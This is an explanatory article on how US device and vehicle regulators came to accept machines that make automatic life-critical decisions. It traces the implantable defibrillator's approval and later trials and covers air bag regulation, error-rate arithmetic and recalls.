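# How regulators came to accept machines making automatic life-critical decisions

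## How devices and vehicles are regulated when a machine acts alone

A machine makes an automatic life-critical decision when it chooses and carries out an action that can save or kill someone, without a human approving that instance. Defibrillators do this when they shock a heart, and air bag controllers do it when they fire a bag in a crash. In the United States, two federal agencies oversee most of these machines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and oversees their recalls. The laws they work under differ on whether a maker has to convince the government of anything before the first sale.

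### Why nobody can approve each shock or each air bag

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) detects dangerous heart rhythms and treats them by itself. An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable unit that analyses the rhythm through pads on the chest and then gives or advises a shock. Both exist mainly to treat ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity in the heart's lower chambers that stops blood flow and kills within minutes unless a shock ends it. The patient, the only person certain to be present, passes out within seconds and can't approve treatment. A cardiologist might well read the rhythm and decide in time, but one is almost never there.

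Even an expert could not decide quickly enough when to fire an air bag. NHTSA's *Advanced Air Bag Inflator and Crash Sensor Testing* lists sled tests, imitating a 30 mph crash into a barrier, in which the inflator's first stage fired at 12 milliseconds and its second at 17 or 32, while a blink takes 100 milliseconds or more. FenderBender's *Air bags*, an article for collision repair shops, explains that a bag that inflates a few milliseconds early may already be deflating when the occupant reaches it, and that one that inflates late hits the occupant a second time. Not every crash calls for an air bag, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes newer air bags as using an algorithm to determine whether to deploy.

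People still exercise judgement, but before or after the machine acts. Engineers write the machine's rule long before any emergency, and regulators either examine the product before sale or monitor its performance in use. Regulators are judging a rule that will apply to thousands of future cases, so they need evidence about its error rates.

### Acting wrongly and failing to act

A machine can make two kinds of error: acting when it shouldn't and failing to act when it should. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action in which the machine acts, and specificity is the share of cases not needing action in which it does not act. A defibrillator that misses one fibrillation in a hundred has a sensitivity of 99 percent, and one that shocks one harmless rhythm in a hundred has a specificity of 99 percent.

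With any given detector, engineers can usually reduce missed emergencies only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Lowering the threshold for firing an air bag makes it fire in more of the crashes that call for it, but also in more of the bumps that don't. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does. A missed fibrillation is nearly always fatal, while a needless shock hurts and frightens the patient and only occasionally does worse. That is a reason to set the machine to act when the signal is unclear, but a weaker one than the difference in harm alone would suggest, because harmless events vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

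Take a detector with 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, and let it judge 100,000 stretches of heart rhythm, of which 100 are ventricular fibrillation. (These are round numbers for the arithmetic, not measurements of any product.)

| | Fibrillation | Other rhythms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector gives a shock | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Detector holds back | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
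| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 shocks, or 9 percent, go to a heart that needs one. The detector is wrong about just 1 percent of harmless rhythms, but there are 999 of those for every fibrillation. In general, if *p* is the share of cases that truly need action, the share of actions that are right equals

(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

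For 99 of every 100 shocks to be right in this example, the detector could make only one false call in 99,900, a specificity of about 99.999 percent.

The same detector looks excellent if bystanders attach it only to people who have already collapsed. If 300 in every 1,000 of those people are in fibrillation, it gives 297 correct shocks and 7 wrong ones, so 98 percent of its shocks are right. A regulator therefore learns little from a maker's claim that a detector is "99 percent accurate" without also knowing who will wear it and how often it will check. An implant that judged the rhythm every ten seconds would make 8,640 judgements a day, and even at 99.9 percent specificity it would raise about nine false alarms daily. Designers reduce false alarms by requiring a rhythm to persist, or by checking again before the shock, but these measures delay treatment and sometimes cause the device to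 miss a case.

Rarity also makes sensitivity hard to prove. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a test detects all of *n* true events, we can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. A hundred perfect detections are therefore still consistent with a miss rate of 3 percent. To rule out a miss rate above one in a thousand, a maker needs about 3,000 true events with no misses. If the emergency strikes few people in any year, that requires either a very large trial or artificial emergencies in a laboratory. Much of device and vehicle regulation concerns how much of this evidence a maker must gather before selling a product, and how much can come from public use afterwards.

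### The FDA sorts devices by risk and asks for proof accordingly

Congress set up the present system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which divide devices into three classes. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, gives as examples an elastic bandage for class I (low risk), a stethoscope for class II (moderate risk) and a silicone breast implant for class III (high risk). Under the general controls, which apply to all three classes, makers must register their factories, list their products, report incidents and, with some exemptions, follow rules on manufacturing quality. For class II, the FDA can add special controls for that kind of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), the FDA's strictest review.

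Under the definition in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, a device belongs in class III if it keeps people alive, plays a major part in preventing damage to their health, or could expose them to an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A defibrillator fits this definition. The law also automatically places new types of device, meaning those not on sale before May 28, 1976, in class III, as the FDA explained in the Federal Register (2015). A device stays there until the agency reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to one that needs no PMA. Since 1997, makers of new devices with low or moderate risk have also been able to request class I or II through a process called De Novo.

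To obtain a PMA, the maker usually needs a clinical study, and it must get an investigational device exemption before putting an unapproved device into patients. It then submits the clinical results, laboratory tests, a description of the device, the proposed labelling and manufacturing information. According to Sarata, the FDA tells the applicant within 45 days whether the file is complete enough to review, and then generally has 180 days to decide, though the total can run longer. The agency also inspects the factory and, for a first-of-a-kind device, normally consults a panel of outside experts. The maker must supply "valid scientific evidence" that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the intended use. The first ICD came to market through this route in 1985.

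The FDA can accept evidence other than a randomised trial. Its definition of valid scientific evidence includes well-controlled investigations, but also studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant experience with a device already on the market.

The requirements loosen again after a device is approved. To change an approved device in a way that affects safety or effectiveness, a maker files a PMA supplement, and the evidence required depends on the type of supplement. A new use, or a significant change in design or performance, requires clinical data. A significant software change can go through a 180-day supplement, for which engineering and animal tests are enough, though some cases also need confirmatory clinical data. A minor software change needs no clinical data. When a machine acts alone, its software is the decision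 rule, so these categories determine how much is known about a new rule before patients depend on it. Sarata quotes the researchers Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim as saying that supplements let makers improve devices quickly but also let high-risk devices win approval with no direct clinical study of the change.

Most devices do not go through PMA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016) cites a count of more than 50,000 devices that makers listed with the FDA in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. About 67 percent were exempt from review before sale, 31 percent came through 510(k) clearance and 1 percent through a PMA.

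In a 510(k) submission, named after a section of the statute, the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the maker must provide performance data showing that they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Clinical data are usually unnecessary, and the FDA does not generally inspect the factory before clearing the device. In 2005 the agency spent an average of $18,200 reviewing a 510(k), compared with $870,000 for a premarket approval application (PMA).

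The weakness of the method is that the predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one, in a chain going back to a device sold before 1976 that no regulator ever assessed. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the 510(k) process was not thoroughly evaluating devices for safety and effectiveness. Over the following years, the FDA asked for more in each submission and retired over 1,000 devices as predicates. There is a fair case for the route when a technology is old and well understood, since a new trial of another similar infusion pump would teach little, but the case is weaker when the machine's decision rule is new.

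In practice, many high-risk devices reached the market without a PMA. When the 1976 law took effect, the FDA temporarily allowed more than 170 types of class III device through on 510(k)s until it could reclassify them or call for PMAs. The Congressional Research Service reports that over 80 percent of new class III devices entered the market this way in the first ten years. In 2009, rules for 26 device types were still awaiting final action. These included AEDs, which stayed on the lighter 510(k) route until a 2015 order.

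### What the FDA learns after the sale

Once a device is in use, the FDA relies heavily on others to report problems. Manufacturers and importers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. Manufacturers have five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals and similar facilities have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA can also order a manufacturer to run further studies.

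GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, gives a figure of 2 to 4 million incident reports a year. The FDA warns against using its public database to calculate error rates or compare products, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported and the reports don't show how often the devices worked. Needless shocks are probably also reported more often than failures to shock. A patient who gets a needless shock knows it and complains, but if an implant fails to act during fibrillation, the patient dies of what looks like heart disease, and there may be no report unless someone reads the device's memory.

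When a problem surfaces, the usual remedy is a recall, which means correcting or removing products already sold. An insulin pump, for example, can be recalled through a software update without being returned. The FDA classifies recalls by danger, numbering them in the opposite order from device classes. Class I is the most serious, with a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and class III covers problems unlikely to hurt anyone.

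Manufacturers start nearly all medical device recalls. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 350 of them class I. The manufacturer had found the problem itself in 96 percent of cases. The FDA formally requested one recall, and it has not ordered a device recall since 1992. This may be because the threat of an order is enough to make companies act first. But GAO also found that the FDA was short of staff. Officials told GAO that staff often don't review manufacturers' progress reports or check in person whether a recall has worked, because they have to concentrate on the most dangerous recalls and the earliest steps. The officials also said the FDA has no power to make a company follow its advice on how to carry out a recall that the company started.

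### NHTSA sets the test and the maker marks its own paper

Vehicle law is ten years older than device law and takes a different approach. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law on September 9, 1966. Its central prohibition, now in title 49 of the U.S. Code, bars anyone from making for sale, selling or importing a new vehicle unless it meets every applicable safety standard and carries a certification that it does.

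Each Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) is a numbered performance rule that sets a minimum result and the conditions of a test, and broadly leaves the engineering to the manufacturer. No. 208 covers occupant protection in a crash and made front air bags compulsory, and No. 127 covers automatic braking. Because a standard applies to every manufacturer, the debate over how well a system must perform takes place once, in public, when NHTSA writes the rule, whereas under a PMA it happens again for each new device.

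The maker certifies its own vehicles, a system known as self-certification. Under *49 USC 30115*, it fixes a permanent label to each vehicle, and may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. NHTSA's compliance office states in *OVSC Mission* that the agency does not certify vehicles or issue approval stickers, labels or certificates. Since 1968 the agency has instead checked samples. Each year the office picks some models, buys them from ordinary dealers and sends them to contract laboratories for testing. If a vehicle appears to fail, the maker may examine the instruments, the results and the vehicle, and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA must hold a public hearing before it makes a final decision that the vehicle does not comply.

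A vehicle maker doesn't have to run the government's test to certify a vehicle. NHTSA has restated its position that the test procedures in the standards govern its own compliance testing, and that a maker may certify a vehicle even if the design prevents the agency from testing it that way. In the same notice, NHTSA withdrew a contrary opinion it had given Google in 2016. The maker needs a reasonable basis for its certification label, but decides for itself what that basis is. Where no standard covers a function, the maker has nothing to certify and may sell the function without showing anyone that it works.

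### How NHTSA finds a defect

The safety act also covers dangers that the standards miss. A vehicle can pass every test and still have a safety defect, which the law defines as a defect that poses an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. A maker must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it, then notify owners within 60 days of that report and offer a free remedy.

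If the manufacturer does not report a defect, NHTSA has to find it. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) sets out the steps. The agency's defects office, with just over 90 employees, receives more than 6,000 complaints a month from the public. Manufacturers also submit "early warning" data every quarter, including claims of death and injury, warranty claims and reports from dealers. Staff screen this information for patterns and rank each suspected defect on a grid of severity and frequency.

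A fault's priority in the grid depends partly on whether a driver would notice it. A fault that could kill reaches the top priority at the second of five frequency levels if a typical driver would get little warning, but only at the fourth if the driver would probably notice it. This suits machines that act alone, since a controller with a bad decision rule may seem to work perfectly until it makes the wrong decision in a crash. But frequency still counts, and serious crashes are rare for any one model, so evidence of a bad rule builds up slowly, through injuries.

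If the pattern looks real, the office opens a preliminary evaluation and demands records from the maker. It can then move to an engineering analysis, in which it runs its own tests and questions rival companies. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months and 18 months for the two stages. After that, the agency can request a recall by letter, formally find a defect, and order the recall, which the Justice Department can enforce in court. Companies usually agree to a recall well before that point, and NHTSA calls these recalls "influenced."

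NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) shows that the agency's pressure influenced only 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025, but those recalls covered about half of the 31.3 million vehicles and other items involved. The agency's investigators seem to matter most in the largest cases, where a recall costs the company most. Recalls also depend on owners, and the law does not require them to respond. For vehicle recalls that began in 2024, the average completion rate was 73.4 percent, the highest for any year since 2014.

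### Who must prove what, and when

European Union countries use a third system for cars, called type approval. Before a new model goes on sale, the maker submits it to a national authority, which has it tested against common rules and issues a certificate for the type. The maker then declares that each car it builds matches the approved type.

In Europe, an authority sees test results before a new car model goes on sale, as the FDA sees results before a class III device does. The European carmaker only has to pass set tests, however, while a company applying for premarket approval (PMA) has to make a case for its particular product. In the United States, a carmaker needs nobody's agreement to start selling. If NHTSA thinks the maker is wrong, the agency has to build a case from a failed test or a pattern of defects when the cars are already on the road.

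The systems differ in who bears the risk while a product is unproven. The PMA requirement keeps an unproven device off the market, and nobody counts the people it might have saved in the meantime. An unproven function can go on sale under self-certification, so the first people it harms become part of the evidence. The difference narrows a good deal after the sale, because both American agencies rely on reports from the companies they regulate and on recalls that those companies start.

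If a company changes the software that controls when an ICD acts, and the change affects safety or effectiveness, it must file a PMA supplement and wait for FDA approval, though it may not have to test the new rule on patients. For a similar change to an air bag controller, the company decides for itself whether the car still meets the standard, attaches the certification label and sells the car, and NHTSA may first learn of the change from someone who was in a crash.

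## The implantable defibrillator approved in 1985

Two Baltimore cardiologists, Michel Mirowski and Morton Mower, spent 16 years bringing to market the ICD that the FDA approved in 1985. When they began, a patient in fibrillation got a shock only if someone with a defibrillator was nearby, which in practice meant in a hospital. *The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a history written for Canadian doctors, traces the idea to the 1966 death of Harry Heller, Mirowski's former chief in Israel. Heller had had repeated bouts of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can turn into fibrillation.

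### From a dog in 1969 to a patient in 1980

Mirowski and Mower started work at Sinai Hospital in July 1969. A month later they tried a crude prototype on a dog, using a paddle from a broken external defibrillator. If a pressure sensor inside the heart detected no pulse for six seconds, the device began to charge, and it delivered a shock at about 50 seconds. Journals rejected their paper on the device before one published it in 1970. A large pacemaker company backed the project for two years, then dropped it because it decided nobody would buy the device.

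In 1972 Mirowski met Stephen Heilman, a physician and engineer who owned a small equipment company called Medrad. Its engineers had a fully implantable defibrillator ready for dogs in 1975. In five anaesthetised dogs, it ended 17 of 18 induced episodes of fibrillation. Mirowski began showing a film of a dog collapsing and getting up again. Some cardiologists accused him of training the dog, and he convinced them only by adding the heart tracing to the film.

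The FDA and the review board at Johns Hopkins Hospital then agreed to a first human implant. According to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, a 2024 review, the surgeon Levi Watkins implanted the device on 4 February 1980 in a 57-year-old woman who had suffered repeated fibrillation long after a heart attack. He opened the left side of her chest to attach one electrode to the tip of the heart, placed another in the large vein above it and put the generator in a pocket in her abdomen. Doctors could not reprogram these early devices, so each one kept the rule its engineers had built in.

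### What the sceptics objected to

Bernard Lown, who had introduced the direct-current external defibrillator in 1962, was the most prominent opponent of the implantable defibrillator. Lown and Axelrod (1972), in *Implanted standby defibrillators*, called the device an "imperfect solution in search of a plausible and practical application." They doubted that it could recognise fibrillation, or that a machine which had sat idle for months would work when needed. They also worried that shocks inside the heart would damage the muscle. Lown had ethical qualms about testing the device, because this meant deliberately putting a patient into fibrillation.

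Lown's main objection was that doctors had no precise way to identify the people who would go into fibrillation, so they would have to operate on a great many to save a few. *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8* (Chaikhouni, 2010) quotes his view that coronary care units and drugs would serve the rare patient at risk better.

The Heart Rhythm Society's *First Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator (ICD)* records that other critics accused Mirowski of trying to build "a bomb inside the body". The accusation had a medical basis. A shock that lands at a vulnerable moment in the heartbeat can speed up a dangerous rhythm or turn it into fibrillation, so a device that fires needlessly might kill a patient who was in no danger. The second model, the AID-B, partly addressed this problem. *The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation of the automatic implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*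 (King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues, 1985) explains that the AID-B timed its shock to the heartbeat to avoid that moment.

Laboratory work could resolve most of the technical doubts. In one set of animal studies, six dogs went through 200 defibrillation attempts without visible damage to the heart muscle. Animal tests could not settle Lown's question about whom to treat. Arthur Moss, a cardiologist in Rochester, New York, wrote to the journal in defence of the inventors, asking how Lown could foresee that someone else's research would prove impractical. More than 20 years later, Moss led the trial that partly answered the question of whom to treat.

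### How the device recognised fibrillation

If the pressure sensor in the prototype broke, it gave the same reading as a heart that had stopped pumping, and the device would shock a healthy patient. Alois Langer, a young engineer at Medrad, developed an electrical test instead. The patent he and his colleagues obtained, *Circuit for monitoring a heart and for effecting cardioversion of a needy heart*, stresses that this detector fails passively, meaning that it does nothing if no signal arrives. A broken wire therefore does not cause repeated shocks, but it does leave the patient unprotected, and the patient may not know.

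Langer's test uses the *probability density function*, which gives the fraction of time a signal spends between two levels. The detector needs only one value of it, the fraction of time near the baseline, the flat line between heartbeats:

*f* = (time the signal spends within a narrow band around the baseline) ÷ (total time).

In a normal rhythm each beat produces a brief spike, and the trace then lies flat until the next one. If the spike lasts a tenth of a second and the heart beats 60 times a minute, *f* is about 90 percent. In fibrillation the trace never settles. It swings continuously up and down and only crosses the baseline on its way past. A smooth wave is a fair stand-in for this: if the band reaches a tenth of the wave's height on either side of the baseline, the wave is inside it for (2/π) × arcsin(0.1) of the time, or about 6 percent. (These figures illustrate the principle and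 are not the device's settings.)

The circuit does this with few parts. A filter removes the slow humps that follow each normal beat, which would otherwise keep the trace off the baseline and make a healthy heart look more like a fibrillating one. An automatic volume control brings the spikes to a standard height, so weak and strong signals are treated the same way. A comparator then checks whether the signal is inside the band, and an integrator keeps a running balance of time outside against time inside. During fibrillation the balance climbs steadily until it crosses a threshold and switches the detector on. The detector switches off only when the balance falls well below that threshold, so a brief quiet period isn't enough to reset it.

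The weakness, as *Probability Density-Function Revisited* (1997) describes, is that *f* also depends on heart rate, because faster beats leave less flat line between them. In some patients, damaged conduction also stretches each spike. With spikes of 0.2 seconds at 150 beats a minute, *f* falls to 50 percent, although the patient may be in no immediate danger.

*Arrhythmia detection and defibrillation system and method* (Langer and Heilman, 1984) describes how the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity became a practical problem. The engineers first set the test so strictly that only fibrillation triggered it. They then realised that very fast ventricular tachycardia, above perhaps 200 beats a minute, can also kill, because the heart no longer has time to fill and pump. When they loosened the test to catch it, some unusual but harmless signals also triggered it. To avoid these false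 alarms, they added a separate circuit that measured heart rate, and the device could give a shock only if the signal passed both tests.

| Rhythm | Time near baseline | Rate above the limit? | Shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, at rest | Long | No | No |
| Normal, during hard exercise | Shorter, but the trace still goes flat between beats | Possibly | No |
| Slower tachycardia with stretched beats | Short | No | No |
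| Very fast ventricular tachycardia | Short | Yes | Yes |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Very short | Yes | Yes |

Suppose each test catches 99 percent of emergencies and wrongly triggers on 5 percent of harmless rhythms. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 98 percent of emergencies and wrongly trigger on only 0.25 percent of harmless rhythms. The real gain was smaller, because a high heart rate makes both tests more likely to trigger. Doctors also had to choose the rate limit for each patient. King-Rankine and colleagues warn that it must account for how fast the patient's heart can beat normally and how fast the dangerous rhythm is likely to be.

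The AID-B delivered its first shock, of about 25 joules, 10 to 30 seconds after an arrhythmia began. If that failed, it could deliver three more, at up to 30 joules. It then needed 35 seconds of non-fibrillating rhythm before it would start a new series. When the Cleveland doctors tested their first patient's implant, it took 13 seconds to recognise the rhythm and charge, which is long enough for a patient to pass out but much shorter than the few minutes fibrillation takes to kill.

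### What the first patients could show

Doctors could induce an arrhythmia and watch the tracing to see whether the device stopped it. In a 1982 report, Mirowski, Mower and Reid wrote that the device had recognised and corrected eight spontaneous arrhythmias and 14 of the 17 that doctors had induced. With so few induced arrhythmias, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 57 to 96 percent. The team also found needless shocks and delays between repeated shocks, and corrected the causes.

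In 1983 Mirowski's group published a mortality analysis of 52 patients with the implant. The patients were extremely ill, since the trial's entry rules at first required at least two cardiac arrests unconnected with a recent heart attack, plus a dangerous heart rhythm recorded despite drug treatment. Within a year 22.9 percent of them had died, 8.5 percent from arrhythmia. The group estimated that 48 percent would have died without the device, which would mean it more than halved their mortality.

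The 48 percent was calculated, because there was no group of similar patients without the device. Watkins and colleagues made the same kind of comparison that year for 65 patients. They put one-year survival at 75 percent for people who received only the implant, against 45 percent without it. The chart that King-Rankine and colleagues reproduce labels the lower curve "hypothetical survival". Such curves are often drawn by treating each patient as having died at the first shock that ended an arrhythmia. But some fast rhythms would have stopped without a shock, and some shocks are given by mistake. The method tends to overstate the device's benefit because it counts these shocks as lives saved.

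Comparing the patients with other arrest survivors is no more reliable. Patients in the trial had lived long enough to reach a specialist hospital, and a surgeon had judged them fit for a chest operation. Some also had bypass surgery or had damaged heart tissue removed, either of which might have prevented later arrhythmias. A randomised trial deals with these problems by assigning the device at random, so that the two groups should differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure.

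By 1989, drug makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two drugs that could calm an irregular heartbeat. Without a randomised trial, it had seemed reasonable to assume that this would prevent deaths. A trial known as CAST then linked the drugs to more deaths, and Maloney (1989) describes doctors worldwide facing calls for advice from frightened patients. The result also casts doubt on any comparison between implant patients and people on drugs, since some of the drugs may have been harming patients.

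Another difficulty is that nobody witnessed four of the 12 deaths in the 52-patient series. Eight patients died of their underlying disease, but the doctors could only presume that an arrhythmia killed the other four, and the device may have failed to act in those cases.

Echt and colleagues published a separate series of 70 patients in 1985. Before treatment, these patients had survived an average of 3.1 arrhythmic episodes, including 1.9 cardiac arrests, and had tried four drugs without success. Follow-up averaged only 8.9 months, and the team calculated that 89.9 percent of patients would not die of heart disease within a year and 98.2 percent would not die suddenly. One patient died after the operation, six had trouble with the leads, two had devices that delivered too little energy, and one had an infection.

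Cardiovascular mortality was 10 percent in Echt's series, while total mortality was 22.9 percent in Mirowski's. The measures aren't quite the same, but much of the gap probably comes from the patients, because the main problem in 32 of Echt's 70 was sustained ventricular tachycardia rather than fibrillation. If mortality can differ this much between two groups who all have implants, we can learn little from comparing implant patients with anyone else until we know how doctors chose them.

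Over the same period, 37 of the 70 patients received 463 shocks, and the doctors couldn't establish the precise reason for most of them. They called this uncertainty, along with the unpleasantness of the shocks, the main clinical problem. The uncertainty also undermines counting shocks as lives saved, and it prevented anyone from calculating the device's specificity in daily life.

These patients also did not all have the same detector. The original device used the baseline test alone, the AID-B required both tests, and most of the devices in Echt's series used heart rate alone. The AID-B entered use only in April 1982, so a patient with one could have contributed at most about a year of follow-up to the 52-patient analysis, published in 1983. Follow-up in that analysis averaged more than 14 months, so much of its evidence must concern the older rule, the baseline test alone.

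The case for the device was stronger than these gaps suggest. Untreated fibrillation outside hospital is almost always fatal, so a tracing that shows fibrillation, a shock and then a normal rhythm is enough to conclude that the shock helped, even without a control group. The uncertainty was about how many patients would have died without the device, how many would soon die of something else, and how much harm the surgery and needless shocks would do.

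### A two-year review and a narrow indication

FDA's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (Non-Crt)* (1985) records that the agency received the premarket approval application on 26 September 1983 and approved it on 4 October 1985. The review took just over two years, against a nominal 180 days. More than 300 patients had received the device by May 1984, and about 400 by 1985. That was a fair number for a life-saving implant in desperate cases, but too few to reveal rare faults. If one device in a thousand had a lethal defect, there was a two-in-three chance that none of 400 would show it.

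The FDA approved the device for patients at high risk of sudden cardiac death. This group included patients who had survived at least one cardiac arrest that was presumably caused by a ventricular arrhythmia and not connected with a new heart attack. It also included patients with recurrent ventricular arrhythmias in whom doctors could still induce a dangerous arrhythmia despite conventional drugs. All were to have a full cardiac evaluation, including electrophysiological testing, in which a specialist stimulates the heart through a catheter to see whether an arrhythmia starts.

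These limits largely avoided Lown's objection, because doctors didn't have to predict who would go into fibrillation when the patient's history had already shown it. They also improved the balance of benefit and harm, since everyone who gets an implant runs the same surgical risk, while the benefit depends on how many would otherwise die of an arrhythmia. On Mirowski's figures, the device saved about 25 lives per 100 patients in the first year. Even if the estimate was badly inflated and only 35 percent would have died without the device, it would still have saved 12 in 100, far more than died from the operation. Watkins reported no surgical deaths among 37 patients who received the implant alone. By contrast, in a group where only 2 percent die of arrhythmia each year, even a perfect device could save at most two in 100 a year, and all 100 would need the operation.

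The risk of error was therefore acceptable for these patients, but would not have been for the general public. The FDA still set somewhat broader criteria than the earliest trial. It accepted patients who had had only one cardiac arrest, where the trial had at first required two, and some who had never had one.

The narrow indication left out most of the people who would die of sudden cardiac death. Half of sudden cardiac deaths are the person's first cardiac event, according to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, a 2018 memo from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. When Medicare began to pay for implants in 1986, it also covered only a limited group. Doctors needed better evidence to justify treating people who had not yet collapsed.

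### The randomised trial of 1996

That evidence came eleven years after approval, from the Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial (MADIT), reported in *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (Moss, Hall and colleagues, 1996). The trial enrolled 196 people over five years. All had survived a heart attack, and their left lower heart chamber pumped out no more than 35 percent of its blood with each beat, a sign of serious damage. They also had short runs of ventricular tachycardia without symptoms, and doctors could induce a dangerous rhythm in the laboratory that drugs did not suppress.

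The trial randomly assigned 95 patients to a defibrillator and 101 to conventional medical treatment. The investigators counted deaths from any cause, so they did not have to judge whether an arrhythmia had caused an unwitnessed death, and the count included anyone killed by the surgery. They used a sequential design, analysing the results as deaths accumulated so that they could stop once the answer was clear. Over an average of 27 months, 15 patients (16 percent) died in the defibrillator group and 39 (39 percent) in the other. The hazard ratio, which compares the two death rates, was 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.82. The implant therefore cut the death rate by an estimated 54 percent, with a range of 18 to 74 percent allowing for chance.

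The trial was small, and trials with sequential designs tend to overstate a benefit when they stop early. Moss and colleagues found no evidence that amiodarone, beta-blockers or any other antiarrhythmic therapy had significantly influenced the result. This matters because most of the comparison group took antiarrhythmic drugs, mainly amiodarone, and after CAST one might suspect that the drugs had caused some of the deaths.

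In 1997, a larger trial called AVID tested the use that the FDA had approved in 1985, which MADIT had not done because its patients had not suffered a cardiac arrest. AVID compared the implant with drugs in people who had survived a life-threatening arrhythmia. Over 18 months, 16 percent of the implant group and 24 percent of the drug group died. The FDA had been right about the device, but the early estimates of its benefit look too high for the typical arrest survivor. Mirowski's group had estimated that 48 percent of patients would die within a year without an implant, twice the share of AVID's drug group that died in a year and a half, though Mirowski's patients were sicker.

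Later trials in people with coronary disease gave a less uniform picture. CMS lists these results, in which a ratio below 1 favours the implant:

| Trial | Patients | Who they were | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADIT, 1996 | 196 | Old heart attack, weak heart, inducible arrhythmia | 0.46 (0.26–0.82) |
| CABG Patch, 1997 | 900 | Weak heart, about to have bypass surgery | 1.07 (0.81–1.42) |
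| MADIT II, 2002 | 1,232 | Heart attack at least a month earlier, very weak heart | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| DINAMIT, 2004 | 674 | Heart attack 6 to 40 days earlier | 1.08 (0.76–1.55) |
| IRIS, 2009 | 898 | Heart attack 5 to 31 days earlier | 1.04 (0.81–1.35) |

The implant did not reduce deaths in people about to have bypass surgery, whose hearts often recover afterwards, or in people who had just had a heart attack. A British assessment that CMS cites found fewer sudden deaths among the heart attack patients but no fewer deaths overall. *Who Benefits From a Defibrillator*, a review of the trials, points to competing risks, because a device that stops arrhythmias can't help someone who is about to die of heart failure. For the same reason, the low rate of arrhythmic deaths in the early series could not show how much longer the patients would live. Lown was wrong that the device had no plausible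 use, but choosing the right patients was as difficult as he had feared.

Use had begun to grow before these results. Relias Media's *The Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* reports 6,000 implants in 1991 and 25,000 by 1997, and attributes the growth to the disappointing record of drugs and the expiry of patents as well as the new trials. By then surgeons could usually run the leads through a vein instead of opening the chest, which lowered the risk of treating healthier patients. Medicare widened its coverage repeatedly between 1991 and 2005, eventually to many people who had never had a dangerous arrhythmia. Most people who receive an ICD as a precaution never need a shock, so for them the detector only has to avoid triggering one during a harmless rhythm.

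## Implanted defibrillators after approval: better settings, untested changes and recalls

When an ICD treats a rhythm that isn't dangerous, cardiologists call it inappropriate therapy. The treatment may be a shock or antitachycardia pacing, which is a burst of small pulses slightly faster than the patient's rhythm. Pacing often ends the rhythm without pain. The doctors who followed the first patients knew that needless shocks happened but usually couldn't tell what caused them. Later implants store the heart signal, so a cardiologist can judge afterwards whether the device was right.

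### What triggers a needless shock, and what it does

*Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a 2025 review, reports that 18 percent of 1,544 ICD patients in one large study had at least one inappropriate shock within five years. In MADIT II, the 2002 trial in people with very weak hearts, 13 percent had one within two years. Two newer studies found rates of 9 to 10 percent in the first year and 15 to 17 percent by five years, so better electronics have not eliminated inappropriate shocks.

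Within five years, 18 percent of patients receive at least one unnecessary shock, even though the detector rarely makes this error. If an implant checks the rhythm every ten seconds, it makes nearly 16 million checks in five years, which works out at roughly one first unnecessary shock per 80 million checks.

Most of these shocks start with a real but harmless fast rhythm. An ICD first measures how fast the lower chambers are beating, and several things can push that rate over the limit. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* ranks the causes in two large trials. The most common was atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers quiver and can drive the lower ones fast, though the heart keeps pumping. The second most common was other fast rhythms that start above the lower chambers, including the normal fast heartbeat of exercise.

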